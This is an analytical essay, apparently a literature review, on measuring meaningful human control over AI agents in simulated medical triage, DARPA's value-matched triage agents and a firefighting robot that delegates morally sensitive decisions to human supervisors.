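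The participants' belief that they had followed their own values is weak evidence that they did. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis from Radboud University, tested decision support without explanations in a similar pandemic triage task. Participants who worked with a biased agent neither resisted its bias nor corrected for it in the team's results. A doctor can make every decision herself and feel in control, but still pass on the agent's preference, even one she would reject if she noticed it.

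### Losing track of the beds

Only six people tried dynamic task allocation, because of a technical problem. They said that dividing the patients with the agent helped them concentrate on their own patients and sped up the work. They trusted the agent with its share because they understood why it had taken those patients, and all six valued being able to overrule the allocation.

Participants complained most about losing track of what was happening. Whenever the agent put a patient in intensive care, the participant had one bed fewer, so most felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. In the bed example, the doctor might still be comparing the man and the woman when the agent gives the bed to a third patient whose case looked routine. Sharing beds therefore reduces how much attention delegation saves. A hospital could set some beds aside for the doctor's patients, but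 then a bed might stay empty while someone needed it.

Some participants dealt with the pressure by relying on the agent. Two said they could safely leave decisions to it because they had noticed it followed their stated values. Another deliberately left patients with the agent so those patients would receive care sooner. That motive is reasonable when waiting harms patients, but it is unrelated to whether the cases were morally sensitive.

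The average rating for feeling responsible for patients' well-being fell from 4.58 out of 5 under decision support to 4.16 under dynamic task allocation. This difference is tiny for a group this size. If the lower average covers the six people who did the round, their ratings fell by only two or three points in total. In the interviews, which are more informative than the ratings, participants said they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for everything the team did.

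The fixed order makes some of these impressions hard to interpret. Everyone had already triaged 32 patients by this round, so the work may have felt faster because they had practised. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated intensive-care triage in Vienna in 2021 and 2022, in which 32 physicians took a median of 198 seconds over their first patient and 152 over their 59th. The order also affected what people wanted back. Five participants in the Dutch study missed the survival statistics, which they could not have done if they had started with dynamic task allocation.

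### Watching one's own values at work

All participants found supervised autonomy uncomfortable. They disliked being unable to overrule the agent, and some disliked how quickly patients arrived. One participant, who had no role in the decisions, said, "I do not feel part of a team." Participants did not feel responsible for what the agent did, and four said that stress and a lack of overview left them with little motivation to supervise it.

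The agent nevertheless applied the participants' own answers to the values questionnaire. Two participants said it had followed those answers, and three said they understood its reasoning. But none of them felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control over the agent, either in this round or under dynamic task allocation.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep control by instructing an agent beforehand. The tracing condition does not require people to feel in control, but van der Waa and colleagues count the experience of control as one component of meaningful human control. They also think people who do not feel responsible will lack the motivation to exercise the control they have.

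However, the study was a weak test of advance control. Participants answered the questionnaire only once, so they could not change an answer after watching the agent and then see it behave differently. Supervised autonomy offers only this kind of control, and it would be surprising if participants had felt it without ever using it. They had also just finished a round in which they could overrule the agent, which may have made being unable to do so more unpleasant.

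It is unclear how many participants preferred each design, because the paper's counts conflict. Van der Waa and colleagues write in one place that three of the seven preferred decision support and two others wanted to combine it with dynamic task allocation. Elsewhere they write that all seven preferred decision support, and then that five ranked it first. The five may be the three plus the two, but "all seven" cannot be right if, as they also write, one person favoured supervised autonomy on condition that people could overrule the agent. They also describe how seven people coped with the workload of dynamic task allocation, although only six tried it, and report an average rating of 3.67 for a group of five, which is impossible with whole-number ratings.

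Six of the seven participants liked supervised autonomy least, and this result is fairly clear despite the mistakes. The apparent preference for decision support is harder to interpret, because that agent also provided the survival statistics. Four participants were interested in dynamic task allocation with a "more mature" agent, meaning one that gave them the information and advice they had received under decision support. They may have liked the statistics at least as much as making every decision themselves.

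### Useful, but unread

In the interviews, all participants called the explanations useful, but under decision support they rated their usefulness at only 3.38 out of 5 on average. Participants seldom read the explanations during the task. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read", and participants suggested visual explanations instead. Another said of supervised autonomy, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". All participants felt they learned more from watching the supervised autonomy agent than from reading its explanations.

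The survival statistics were an exception. Participants treated them as an explanation of the agent's reasoning, although the researchers had not presented them that way. Participants evidently found facts about the patients more useful than an account of how the agent had weighed those facts. Such facts help people make the decision, but they don't show whether the agent weighed them sensibly.

When people rate an AI's explanations as useful afterwards, that is poor evidence that they used them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they prescribed drugs for a mannequin with an AI's advice. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at the explanations,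 for any of the four types. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

The Vienna experiment gives another reason to be wary of praise. Laxar and colleagues told physicians that two AI systems would estimate patients' chances of survival. Both systems gave the same estimates, but one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced its estimate. The values in the chart were randomly generated. Physicians typically moved 31 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards the advice with the chart and 35 per cent without it, and the difference was not significant. In February 2023, months after the experiment, those who remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with the chart at a median of 7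 out of 10, and in the other at 4. An explanation can apparently leave a good impression even if it contains no information about the system and doesn't change how people use its advice.

The interview study's method may also have discouraged reading. Nagendran and colleagues point out that thinking aloud adds mental work and can change how people approach a task. Van der Waa's participants had to talk while they triaged patients under time pressure, and might have read more if they had worked in silence.

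Participants most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their first decision. This is sensible when time is limited, but it will not catch mistakes that the person and the agent share. Suppose the doctor with the faulty blood-pressure cuff had looked only at the screen. She and the agent would both have believed the low reading and agreed that the man should get the bed. A feature attribution with blood pressure at the top might have prompted her to check the reading, but she would have had no reason to open it because the agent agreed with her.

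### Trust that nobody checks

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted the explanations to help people judge how far to trust the agent. But trust can stop people from reading them. One participant ignored the explanations because he thought the agent represented other doctors. People who skip the explanations because they already trust the agent don't find out whether their trust is justified. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected automation bias and called for more research on how it affects the use of explanations.

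The participants themselves mostly blamed time pressure. Two of them, for example, left patients with the agent under dynamic task allocation without reviewing the explanations, because reviewing them would have taken too long. If lack of time is the cause, shorter explanations or a quieter ward should get people to read them, but people who trust the agent too much may not read them even when they have time. The study cannot separate the two causes, because participants worked under time pressure in every round.

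Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that researchers should pay at least as much attention to how and when agents present explanations as to what the explanations contain. Showing a picture instead of a paragraph would save time, but users could accept it just as easily without checking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes a more promising approach for chest X-rays, in which "evidence cards" encourage the user to check the AI's recommendation against the original image. A triage agent could link "falling blood pressure" to the readings in the patient's file. This would help users catch factual errors, but it would not help with disagreements about values.

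They also suggested that agents monitor people's workload and reliance, for example through physiological measurements, and adapt their explanations accordingly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a related idea with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. The doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower.

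In a further experiment, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, the assistant added reasons why its advice might be wrong, written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The reasons reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent, both among the doctors and laypeople answering science questions. Always showing them was less effective. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced overreliance in the science quiz, which suggests that slowing people down can help even without new information.

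This is good evidence that the timing of an explanation matters, but the approach would be hard to use on a ward. It relied on people reporting their trust in the assistant after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, none of their five methods could reliably detect when it was high or low. Participants also learned the right answer each time, so they could adjust their trust accordingly, but people making moral decisions rarely get that feedback.

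Van der Waa and colleagues also wanted agents to motivate people to stay involved, since others can hold them responsible for the agent's decisions. This makes sense if the person can overrule the agent. Under supervised autonomy, it would make her feel responsible for decisions she cannot stop, and risk making her the "ethical scapegoat" of the 2020 paper. They also noticed that participants wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when overloaded, and proposed protecting people from this. But an agent that limits how many patients a doctor can take back would weaken the doctor's power to overrule it, which everyone who tried dynamic task allocation had valued.

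Their proposal for advance control is more convincing. They suggested that when a person's instructions have delayed effects, the agent should explain what those effects will be, for instance by simulating its own behaviour. Before her shift, when no patients are waiting, a doctor who was about to give parents priority could see which of last night's patients would have lost a bed. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* later tested explanations of possible consequences in simulated firefighting, but the agent gave them during the task, as it allocated decisions.

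## Measuring control in the triage task

In February 2021, three months after the interviews with health professionals, Van den Bosch and colleagues ran an experiment with 21 people in the simulated pandemic hospital. They mainly wanted to know whether researchers can measure meaningful human control, and they used the three team designs to create differences that a good measure should detect. The timing probably made the task feel more serious. Many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon reach "code black", when they could no longer treat everyone normally, and the public was fiercely debating whether social factors should affect who gets care.

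None of the participants worked in or studied medicine. Like the health professionals, they triaged 16 patients alone and then 16 under each design. The researchers randomised the order of the three designs, which removes one of the main problems with the interviews. But the solo round always came first, so any improvement with an agent may have come partly from practice. Participants answered the questionnaire about their values after the solo round, when they already had some experience of triage.

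The agents explained very little. A short video before each round showed how the collaboration worked. Under decision support, the researchers warned participants that the agent's statistics and advice could contain errors. Under dynamic task allocation, the agent alerted them when the care it preferred for a patient was unavailable. The paper describes no feature attributions or contrastive explanations like those in the interview study, so the experiment compares ways of dividing the work and can't show what explanations add. Participants felt less involved under supervised autonomy. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect this was because the agent gave few cues about its behaviour, a plausible cause that they did not test, and they recommend explanations for highly autonomous agents.

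### Three kinds of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is a person's experience of being in control. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow guidelines from an outside authority, and moral control is the ability to make it act on the person's own values.

Subjective control was measured through four statements that participants rated after each round, such as "I felt time pressure when making my choices". Participants also saw four randomly selected patients again and reported how content they were with the decision about each.

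Measuring normative control required an expert, so an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience went through all 64 patient cards and judged which levels of care for each patient would comply with the guidelines. A team's score is the share of its decisions that he considered compliant.

For moral control, each decision scores +1, 0 or −1 against the participant's stated values. If she prioritizes married people, she scores +1 when a married patient goes to intensive care, 0 for the ward and −1 for home. Her score for the round is the average over 16 patients.

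The researchers also measured moral load, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles, and counted how many simulated patients were alive after a day. The table gives the results. The p-values in its first two rows were calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant, meaning that differences this large would be unlikely if the designs had no effect.

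| Measure | Result | Test across the four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | No significant difference | Friedman 6.17, p about 0.10 |
| Contentment with recalled decisions | Average 3.1, no significant difference | Friedman 3.74, p about 0.29 |
| Compliance with guidelines | 54 per cent overall; highest under dynamic task allocation, then decision support | F = 18.79, p < 0.05 |
| Agreement with stated values | Close to zero in every round | F = 2.49, p = 0.09 |
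| Moral load | Lowest under supervised autonomy | Friedman 9.44, p < 0.05 |
| Surviving patients | Most under decision support, then dynamic task allocation | F = 33.7, p < 0.01 |

### Feeling in control while only watching

Participants generally reported feeling in control, and the design made no significant difference, even though they could only watch under supervised autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which none of the health professionals felt that they had controlled that agent by answering questions beforehand. A study of 21 people can easily miss a real difference. The questionnaire is probably also part of the reason, because none of its four statements mentions the agent. They cover whether the participant had an overview, felt time pressure, made appropriate decisions and distributed care well. Someone who only watched a competent agent could score well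 on most of them.

Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that a participant might agree with one statement, that care was well distributed, despite having had little or no control over the agent, or while thinking only of her own decisions. They still conclude that their measurements of subjective control are "sensitive enough to detect differences" between designs. In support, they cite moral load and how believable and engaging participants found each design, but none of these measures felt control. They also write that people were more likely to be discontented with the decisions under supervised autonomy, although the difference in contentment was not significant.

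The result for moral load is statistically clearer. Moral load was lower under supervised autonomy than in each of the other three rounds, which did not differ significantly from one another. A hospital might welcome this as relief for its doctors, or worry that they had stopped thinking about the patients. Part of the drop may come from the questionnaire, because three of its four statements are about choices the participants had to make, for example whether they felt uncomfortable with some of them. Participants made no choices during the supervised autonomy round, so lower scores would be expected even if they cared just as much.

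### Complying by luck, or because of the agent

Teams complied with the guidelines most often under dynamic task allocation, followed by decision support. Compliance was lower under supervised autonomy, where it did not differ significantly from working alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this pattern to human control, arguing that compliance was best when the person had the final word, either directly or by dividing the patients, and worse when the person could not influence the agent's decisions.

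The solo round does not fit this explanation, because participants complied least when they made every decision themselves, without an agent. If compliance measured control, they would have had the least control in that round. Compliance seems more likely to reflect how good the decisions were, which depends on practice and the agent's help as well as on control.

The researchers admit that a team can comply by coincidence and call compliance a weak measure of normative control. They argue that systematic and sustained compliance generally does demonstrate control, especially alongside other evidence, such as the participant's own account of her decisions. This addresses luck, but sustained compliance could also come from the agents alone. The agents in this experiment had the guidelines built into their scoring rule, and a better agent of this kind could comply consistently even if its supervisor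 paid no attention.

The overall figure of 54 per cent is also weaker evidence about the participants than it seems, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds there were. There were more severely ill patients than intensive-care beds, so some decisions were bound to count as violations. A participant could also lose points for planning ahead. Suppose she sends a severely ill but fit patient to the ward because she expects him to survive there, and keeps the intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The nurse would probably mark this as a violation, even though the guidelines are meant to benefit as many people as possible.

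Van den Bosch and colleagues write that participants discovered this strategy, but later acknowledge that they can't tell from their study whether anyone used it or whether it worked. They suggest having several experts judge each decision in context. This would be an improvement, though it would take more work and the experts might disagree.

Survival and compliance favour different designs. The pairwise tests imply that significantly more patients survived under decision support than under dynamic task allocation, but compliance was significantly higher under dynamic task allocation. The survival figures come from a simple health model for which the researchers claim no medical validity, so they are not a sound basis for choosing a design for a real hospital. The same conflict could easily arise in reality, however. Even with better measurements of control, a hospital would then have to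 decide how much it cares about its guidelines compared with the number of survivors.

### Stated values that left no trace

Average moral control scores were −0.02 when participants worked alone, 0.12 under decision support, −0.22 under dynamic task allocation and −0.14 under supervised autonomy. There was no sign that the values participants had stated influenced the decisions in any round.

Van den Bosch and colleagues mostly blame their questionnaire for being too superficial. They also suggest that participants may have had no moral beliefs about these characteristics, or that the patient cards were too abstract to stir feelings. These explanations may be true of the participants, but they don't explain the score for supervised autonomy. That agent calculated its decisions partly from the stated values, however little thought had gone into them, so a score around zero probably means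 something is wrong with the scoring.

One flaw is that the scoring ignores how ill the patient is. Suppose a participant favours married people, and a married patient has mild symptoms. Under the revised scoring rule, the agent will almost always send the patient home. That decision is sensible, and the participant may well agree with it, but it scores −1.

The score also covers decisions in which personal values were not supposed to matter. The researchers told participants to follow the guidelines as far as possible and to use their own values only where the guidelines gave no clear answer. A participant who wanted to favour older people would therefore lose points for obeying guidelines that favour the young. Participants whose values conflicted with the guidelines could not get full marks for both normative and moral control, however well they supervised.

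The reported spread of the scores raises further doubts. For decision support, the standard deviation is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1. If this is the spread between participants, almost everyone must have either followed their values in every decision or violated them in every decision, which is hard to believe.

A better test would use pairs of patients who are equally ill and differ only in a characteristic the participant cares about. The researchers could then see which patient gets the last bed. They would still need a better way to find out what the participant cares about, but they would not confuse the effect of her values with the effect of the patients' symptoms.

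### Giving people a biased agent

Tracking, the first condition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, concerns what a system would have done in different circumstances. Counting good decisions in one set of circumstances can't show this, so an experimenter can learn more by changing the agent and seeing whether the people who work with it compensate for the change.

The Radboud thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, gave some participants a sound agent and others a biased one. People in full control should have cancelled out the bias, but the participants did not. The journal version, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), is more cautious. It calls the study exploratory and concludes only that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to correct an agent's bias. No agent in the study explained its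 advice, so the result is a warning about unexplained advice, but it isn't evidence that explanations would have solved the problem.

*Just Following AI Orders*, a 2022 experiment, found something similar outside triage and tested a remedy. Participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. With recommendations from a biased algorithm, both clinicians and laypeople called the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the situation, without recommending an action, participants kept their original, unbiased judgement. This suggests that the form of advice can matter a good deal, even when the person makes the final decision.

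Experiments like these avoid part of the problem of judging moral decisions. If researchers agree that a caller's race or religion should make no difference, they can check whether it does across many calls, without knowing whether any particular caller really needed the police.

The approach works less well when people disagree about which characteristics should count. In the bed example, suppose the agent gives the man extra points for being 45, apart from any effect of age on survival, and the doctor overrules it. If her hospital forbids age preferences, she has corrected a bias. If it uses guidelines like those in the simulation, which favour younger patients, she may have broken the rules. An experimenter who counted how often doctors overruled the agent could not tell whether a higher number was good or bad.

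A claim that one way of supervising an agent is better than another needs a stated standard, such as a set of guidelines, the supervisor's considered values, a ban on using certain characteristics, or the number of patients who survive. Researchers should choose the standard before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one favours their preferred design.

### Matching an agent to one person

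The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried another approach to decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its In the Moment programme develops triage agents that share the priorities of a particular, trusted person. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, says the programme seeks a numerical score for how well an agent matches a person, as a basis for appropriate trust. By trust he means a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the agent. DARPA (2022) originally planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a matched agent, an ordinary agent and a human, without saying which was which, and then ask which of the three they would delegate to.

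To match an agent to a person, researchers need scenarios in which different priorities lead to different choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides such scenarios for medical triage. Each scenario's writer labelled the possible answers by what they reveal, such as high or low risk aversion, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both injured. An ordinary language model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When prompted to give great weight to moral desert, the model treats the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

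The clearest results on delegation are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The slides report results for 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Text scenarios measured how much each person tended to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, or look for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Participants then saw the decisions of AI systems that matched their priorities to different degrees, and rated how much they trusted each system.

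Trust was higher when the match was closer, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks larger, since participants who delegated chose the matched agent over the ordinary one in 85 per cent of forced choices. Those choices measure preference between the two agents, not how many medics would rather have kept the decision.

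The method has a clear advantage over the questionnaire in the Dutch experiment because it infers people's priorities from choices about specific patients. McVay and colleagues report that these priorities predicted whom people treated and evacuated first in a virtual-reality exercise. An agent built this way may well do what the medic would have done.

That achieves less than it seems to, because what the medic would have done may be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who tends to treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded stranger breaks this rule, and so does an agent that copies her. She would probably trust that agent more than one that followed the law. By the Dutch researchers' definitions, the agent would be under her moral control, but the team would fail on normative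 control. If she regretted this tendency and tried to resist it, her moral control would be doubtful too.

An agent can also make the same choice as someone for different reasons. In the bed example, the doctor might pick the man because he gains more from intensive care, while the agent picks him because he is younger. They would agree in this case, but disagree in one where the younger patient gains less. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment that separates agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. Each participant gets three advisers for everyday dilemmas. One matches both the decision and the reasons that fit the participant's values, another matches only the decision, and the third matches only the reasons. Participants then say whether they would consult each adviser, let it draft a message for review, or let it act for them. The distinction is useful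 for triage too, because a medic who delegates future decisions relies on the agent's reasons in cases she has not seen.

A pilot study within In the Moment, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), looked at whether explanations affect trust. In it, 263 people without triage training made choices in short scenarios, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario. Some participants saw its reasons, some could open them with a button, and others got none. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Trust was somewhat lower without explanations than with the button, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

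Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations matter, and that they have the greatest effect on people who already agree with the AI. But in their estimates, showing an explanation raised the odds of higher trust by about half when the decision-maker's choice was the opposite of the participant's, and by only about a tenth when it was the same. The study found no significant interaction between agreement and explanations, so this difference may also be due to chance. If it held up, it could mean that people respect a decision more once they hear a good reason for it, or that they are too easily talked out of their own view, and trust ratings can't be used to tell which.

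The programme is also moving towards less human involvement in individual decisions. Its second phase began in April 2025 and aims at delegation with the human off the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors. The medic would then exercise control by choosing an agent beforehand, much as under supervised autonomy. To make an informed choice, she would need to know how the agent behaves when its priorities conflict with the guidelines, not just that it resembles her.

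British scientists tried the programme's methods with military medics in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in March 2026, describes how the medics reviewed decisions by an AI that either shared their priorities or did not. They then said whether they would trust that "medic" enough to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This kept general attitudes to machines from affecting the answers, but a medic in the field would know she was handing her patients to a machine and might decide differently.

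## A firefighting robot that hands decisions to people

An agent that shares decisions with a person needs a way to tell which ones to hand over. The triage agents handed over the choice between two patients when their scores were close and only one bed was left, but that rule applies only in a hospital that is short of beds. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, a 2025 paper, Ruben Verhagen, Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman tried a more general method. Their simulated firefighting robot predicts a number for how morally sensitive each decision is, and hands the decision to a person if the number is above a threshold.

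Outside the simulation, the Rotterdam fire brigade already sends robots with cameras, temperature sensors and a fire hose into buildings that are too dangerous for people, according to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). Firefighters mostly steer these robots by remote control. A more autonomous robot would save the operator work, but it would also face choices that people would want to think about before leaving them to a machine.

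In the simulation, a robot searches 14 offices for victims while a participant supervises it through buttons and messages. Each simulated minute lasts six seconds, and the building can burn for 150 of them before it collapses, so a task takes at most 15 real minutes. The team faces four kinds of decision: whether to search for victims or contain the fire, whether to put out a fire or first evacuate the people near it, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

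### Putting a number on moral sensitivity

Expert firefighters told the researchers which features of a situation mattered most for each of the four decisions. In a survey, 54 people then rated the moral sensitivity of situations described to them, from 0 (not sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). They also said how the features would have to change to make their rating much higher or lower. Eight situations per person would yield only 432 ratings, so most of the 1,153 data points presumably came from the answers about changes. The researchers used the data to fit a linear formula for each decision.

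The formula for a rescue starts at 6.47. It subtracts 0.050 for every minute left before the building collapses, 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. If 40 minutes are left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source, the predicted sensitivity is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47.

The researchers built two agents that differ only in their threshold for handing decisions to a person. The cautious agent hands over any decision above 3.5, so it asks the person whether to send firefighters in. The more autonomous agent has a threshold of 5.0 and makes this decision itself. With either agent, the person can take a decision back or hand one to the agent.

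The survey also asked people how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision. On average, their comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2, which lies between these thresholds. In the rescue example, the prediction passes 4.2 when about 45 minutes are left, but the autonomous agent only starts asking at about 29. For the 16 minutes in between, which last about a minute and a half in real time, the agent keeps a decision that the average respondent would not want it to make, unless the supervisor notices and takes it back.

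In the formula for choosing between searching and containing the fire, one person in the building adds 4.63 points to the sensitivity rating and several people add 4.65. In the formula for sending firefighters to find the source, several people add half a point less than one person does. A temperature close to the safety threshold also makes that decision more sensitive than a temperature clearly above or below it. Respondents seem to have rated a decision as sensitive partly because it was difficult, and not only because of the number of lives at stake.

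Handing difficult decisions to people makes sense, but some easy decisions are also grave. If the building is about to collapse, it may be obvious that nobody should go in, although someone inside will die as a result. A fire service might want a commander to answer for that decision even though any competent commander would make the same one.

The 4.2 benchmark is limited in a different way, because it reflects when people would feel uneasy about a robot deciding, not when the robot would decide badly. The researchers accept that there is no absolute truth about when an agent should hand over a decision, and argue that a threshold based on people's comfort is better than an arbitrary one. That seems right, as long as nobody treats 4.2 as the point where human judgement becomes more reliable than the robot's.

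### Two agents and three explanations

Each of the 72 participants worked with both agents, in two different buildings. The researchers varied the order of the agents and swapped their names, Brutus and Titus, between participants. Each participant saw only one of three types of explanation.

All three types covered the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted sensitivity. One group got only this information. A second group also got a feature attribution, a chart made with a common method called SHAP, which starts from an average prediction and shows how much each feature raises or lowers it. In the rescue example, the chart would show the effects of the remaining time, the temperature and the distance. The third group instead got a consequence explanation, which listed the possible good and bad results of both options. For the same rescue, it might read, "If firefighters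 go in, the victim may survive, but the firefighters may be injured. If they stay out, they will be safe, but the victim may die."

The feature attribution explains the robot's calculation, while the consequence explanation describes what is at stake. The comparison therefore can't show whether people would respond better to consequences than to features if both explained the same thing.

The comparison also favoured the consequence explanations. The researchers wrote them by hand before the study, using their knowledge of the simulation, whereas a real robot would have to predict the consequences in a building full of smoke. They also describe no faults in either agent, such as a broken temperature sensor, that a feature attribution could have exposed, so a supervisor who studied the chart carefully would have found little to correct.

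### A score set by the weakest component

The researchers measured meaningful human control using five components. They converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the final score. This "cascade" approach comes from research on automated driving.

| Component | How the researchers measured it | How often it set the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of control | Seven statements, for example about time pressure and keeping an overview | 19% |
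| Involvement | Questions about the situation during two pauses | 19% |
| Understanding of the agent | Questions about the agent during the same pauses | 39% |
| Interaction with the agent | Share of the agent's allocations that the participant handled correctly | 10% |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two ratings of who is responsible for bad outcomes | 12% |

Suppose a supervisor scores 0.9 on four components but only 0.4 on understanding the agent. Her control score is 0.4, the lowest of the five, rather than their average of 0.8. She can't raise it by paying closer attention to the fire. This fits the idea that control has several necessary conditions.

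However, a single number doesn't show which component was weak. Verhagen and colleagues had discussed the approach with a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control. One expert objected that combining the scores removes information, and the others agreed. The experts also opposed setting a minimum score for adequate control.

Taking the lowest value also means that one poor measurement can distort the whole score. Understanding of the agent was most often the lowest value, and some of the questions used to measure it test memory more than understanding. Participants were asked when the robot hands over decisions, but also which victim it found in a particular office. A participant who knew exactly when the robot would ask for help could still get a low control score because she had forgotten who was in office 9.

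The responsibility component has an odder problem. Participants rated how responsible they held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes. The researchers averaged the two ratings and do not mention reversing the robot's. If they didn't reverse it, a participant who blamed the robot for everything that went wrong would have scored higher for understanding her own responsibility.

The interaction component matters most for comparing the agents. A participant who never pressed a reallocation button got full marks with the cautious agent, but with the autonomous agent this counted as a mistake every time the agent kept a decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. This scoring is defensible, because an agent that keeps too many decisions needs more supervision. But it made the autonomous agent likely to score worse on control regardless of what the participants thought or felt.

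### Who decides when nobody intervenes

Participants did have less control over the autonomous agent according to this score, and they also trusted it less morally.

| | Cautious agent | Autonomous agent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to the person | 71% | 19% | Set by the thresholds |
| Trust in the agent's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | No |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Yes |
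| Control score (0 to 100) | 50.6 | 46.9 | Yes |

The differences between the agents are modest. Moral trust, measured with words such as "ethical" and "sincere", was fairly high for both. The control scores are less than four points apart, and part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined the interaction component. That component set the final score in 19 per cent of cases with the autonomous agent and only 1 per cent with the cautious one. But the experience of control set the score more often with the cautious agent (26 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent), probably because making more decisions is more demanding.

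In the survey, participants also agreed less with how the autonomous agent divided the decisions, and they overruled it more often. But they overruled it much less often than the 4.2 benchmark required. When the autonomous agent kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, participants took it back only 27 per cent of the time on average, even though they had the authority to intervene and a button to do it with.

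The cautious agent would have handed over all of those decisions without the supervisor having to do anything. Lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 3.5 raised the share of decisions that went to people by 52 percentage points, far more than any explanation did. The researchers recommend involving people more, and a good reason to do so is that supervisors rarely intervened. If a fire service wants a person to make a certain kind of decision, it should program the robot to hand that decision over, because it can't count on the supervisor to step in.

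The evidence that people prefer being more involved is weaker. Only 53 per cent of the participants noticed a difference between an agent that handed over 71 per cent of decisions and one that handed over 19 per cent. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious agent, 11 preferred the autonomous one and 5 had no preference. If people with a preference were equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The lower trust and agreement also suggest that people want more involvement, but 22 people out of 72 are weak support for that as a general claim.

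It is troubling that so many participants missed the difference. The tracing condition requires someone who understands what the system can do, and knowing how many decisions it makes itself is a basic part of that understanding. If a software update raised the threshold on a real robot, many operators might not realise that they were now making far fewer of the important decisions. The experiment may exaggerate the problem a little. The two buildings also differed, which made the agents harder to compare, and the researchers asked about differences in an open question that some participants may have answered carelessly. But a real operator may have no second robot for comparison, which could make a difference harder to notice.

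### Small effects of explaining consequences

The type of explanation had no significant effect on either kind of trust, but it affected how often people overruled the agents. Participants who saw consequence explanations accepted a smaller share of the allocations than either those who saw feature attributions or those who got no additional information. The difference came mainly from decisions they took back from the robot.

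The type of explanation had a small effect on what people did with each allocation. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.086. Judging from the published statistics, this figure is based on about 1,900 allocations, or roughly 26 per participant. The significance test treats these as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the very low p-values overstate the certainty. The effect is probably real, though, because a separate test comparing participants' overall agreement rates also found a difference, with p-values below 0.05.

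With the autonomous agent, participants who saw explanations of consequences took back a growing share of decisions as the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1. In the other two groups, the share stayed about the same. If this pattern is real, consequence explanations helped people identify roughly the decisions they should have taken back. But the researchers drew it from a chart that splits the data into small subsets, some with as few as 12 allocations, where one click can change the percentage by eight points. Another experiment would have to test the pattern directly.

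The researchers had preregistered a prediction that consequence explanations would also raise the control score, but they found no significant effect (p = 0.17). This may be because the lowest component sets the score, so an improvement in one component doesn't raise it if another is then low. Interaction set the score in only 4 per cent of cases with consequence explanations, compared with 10 per cent with feature attributions and 16 per cent without additional information. The experience of control set it in 24 per cent of cases with consequence explanations, compared with about 17 and 16 per cent in the other two conditions. People may have intervened more appropriately but also felt more strained.

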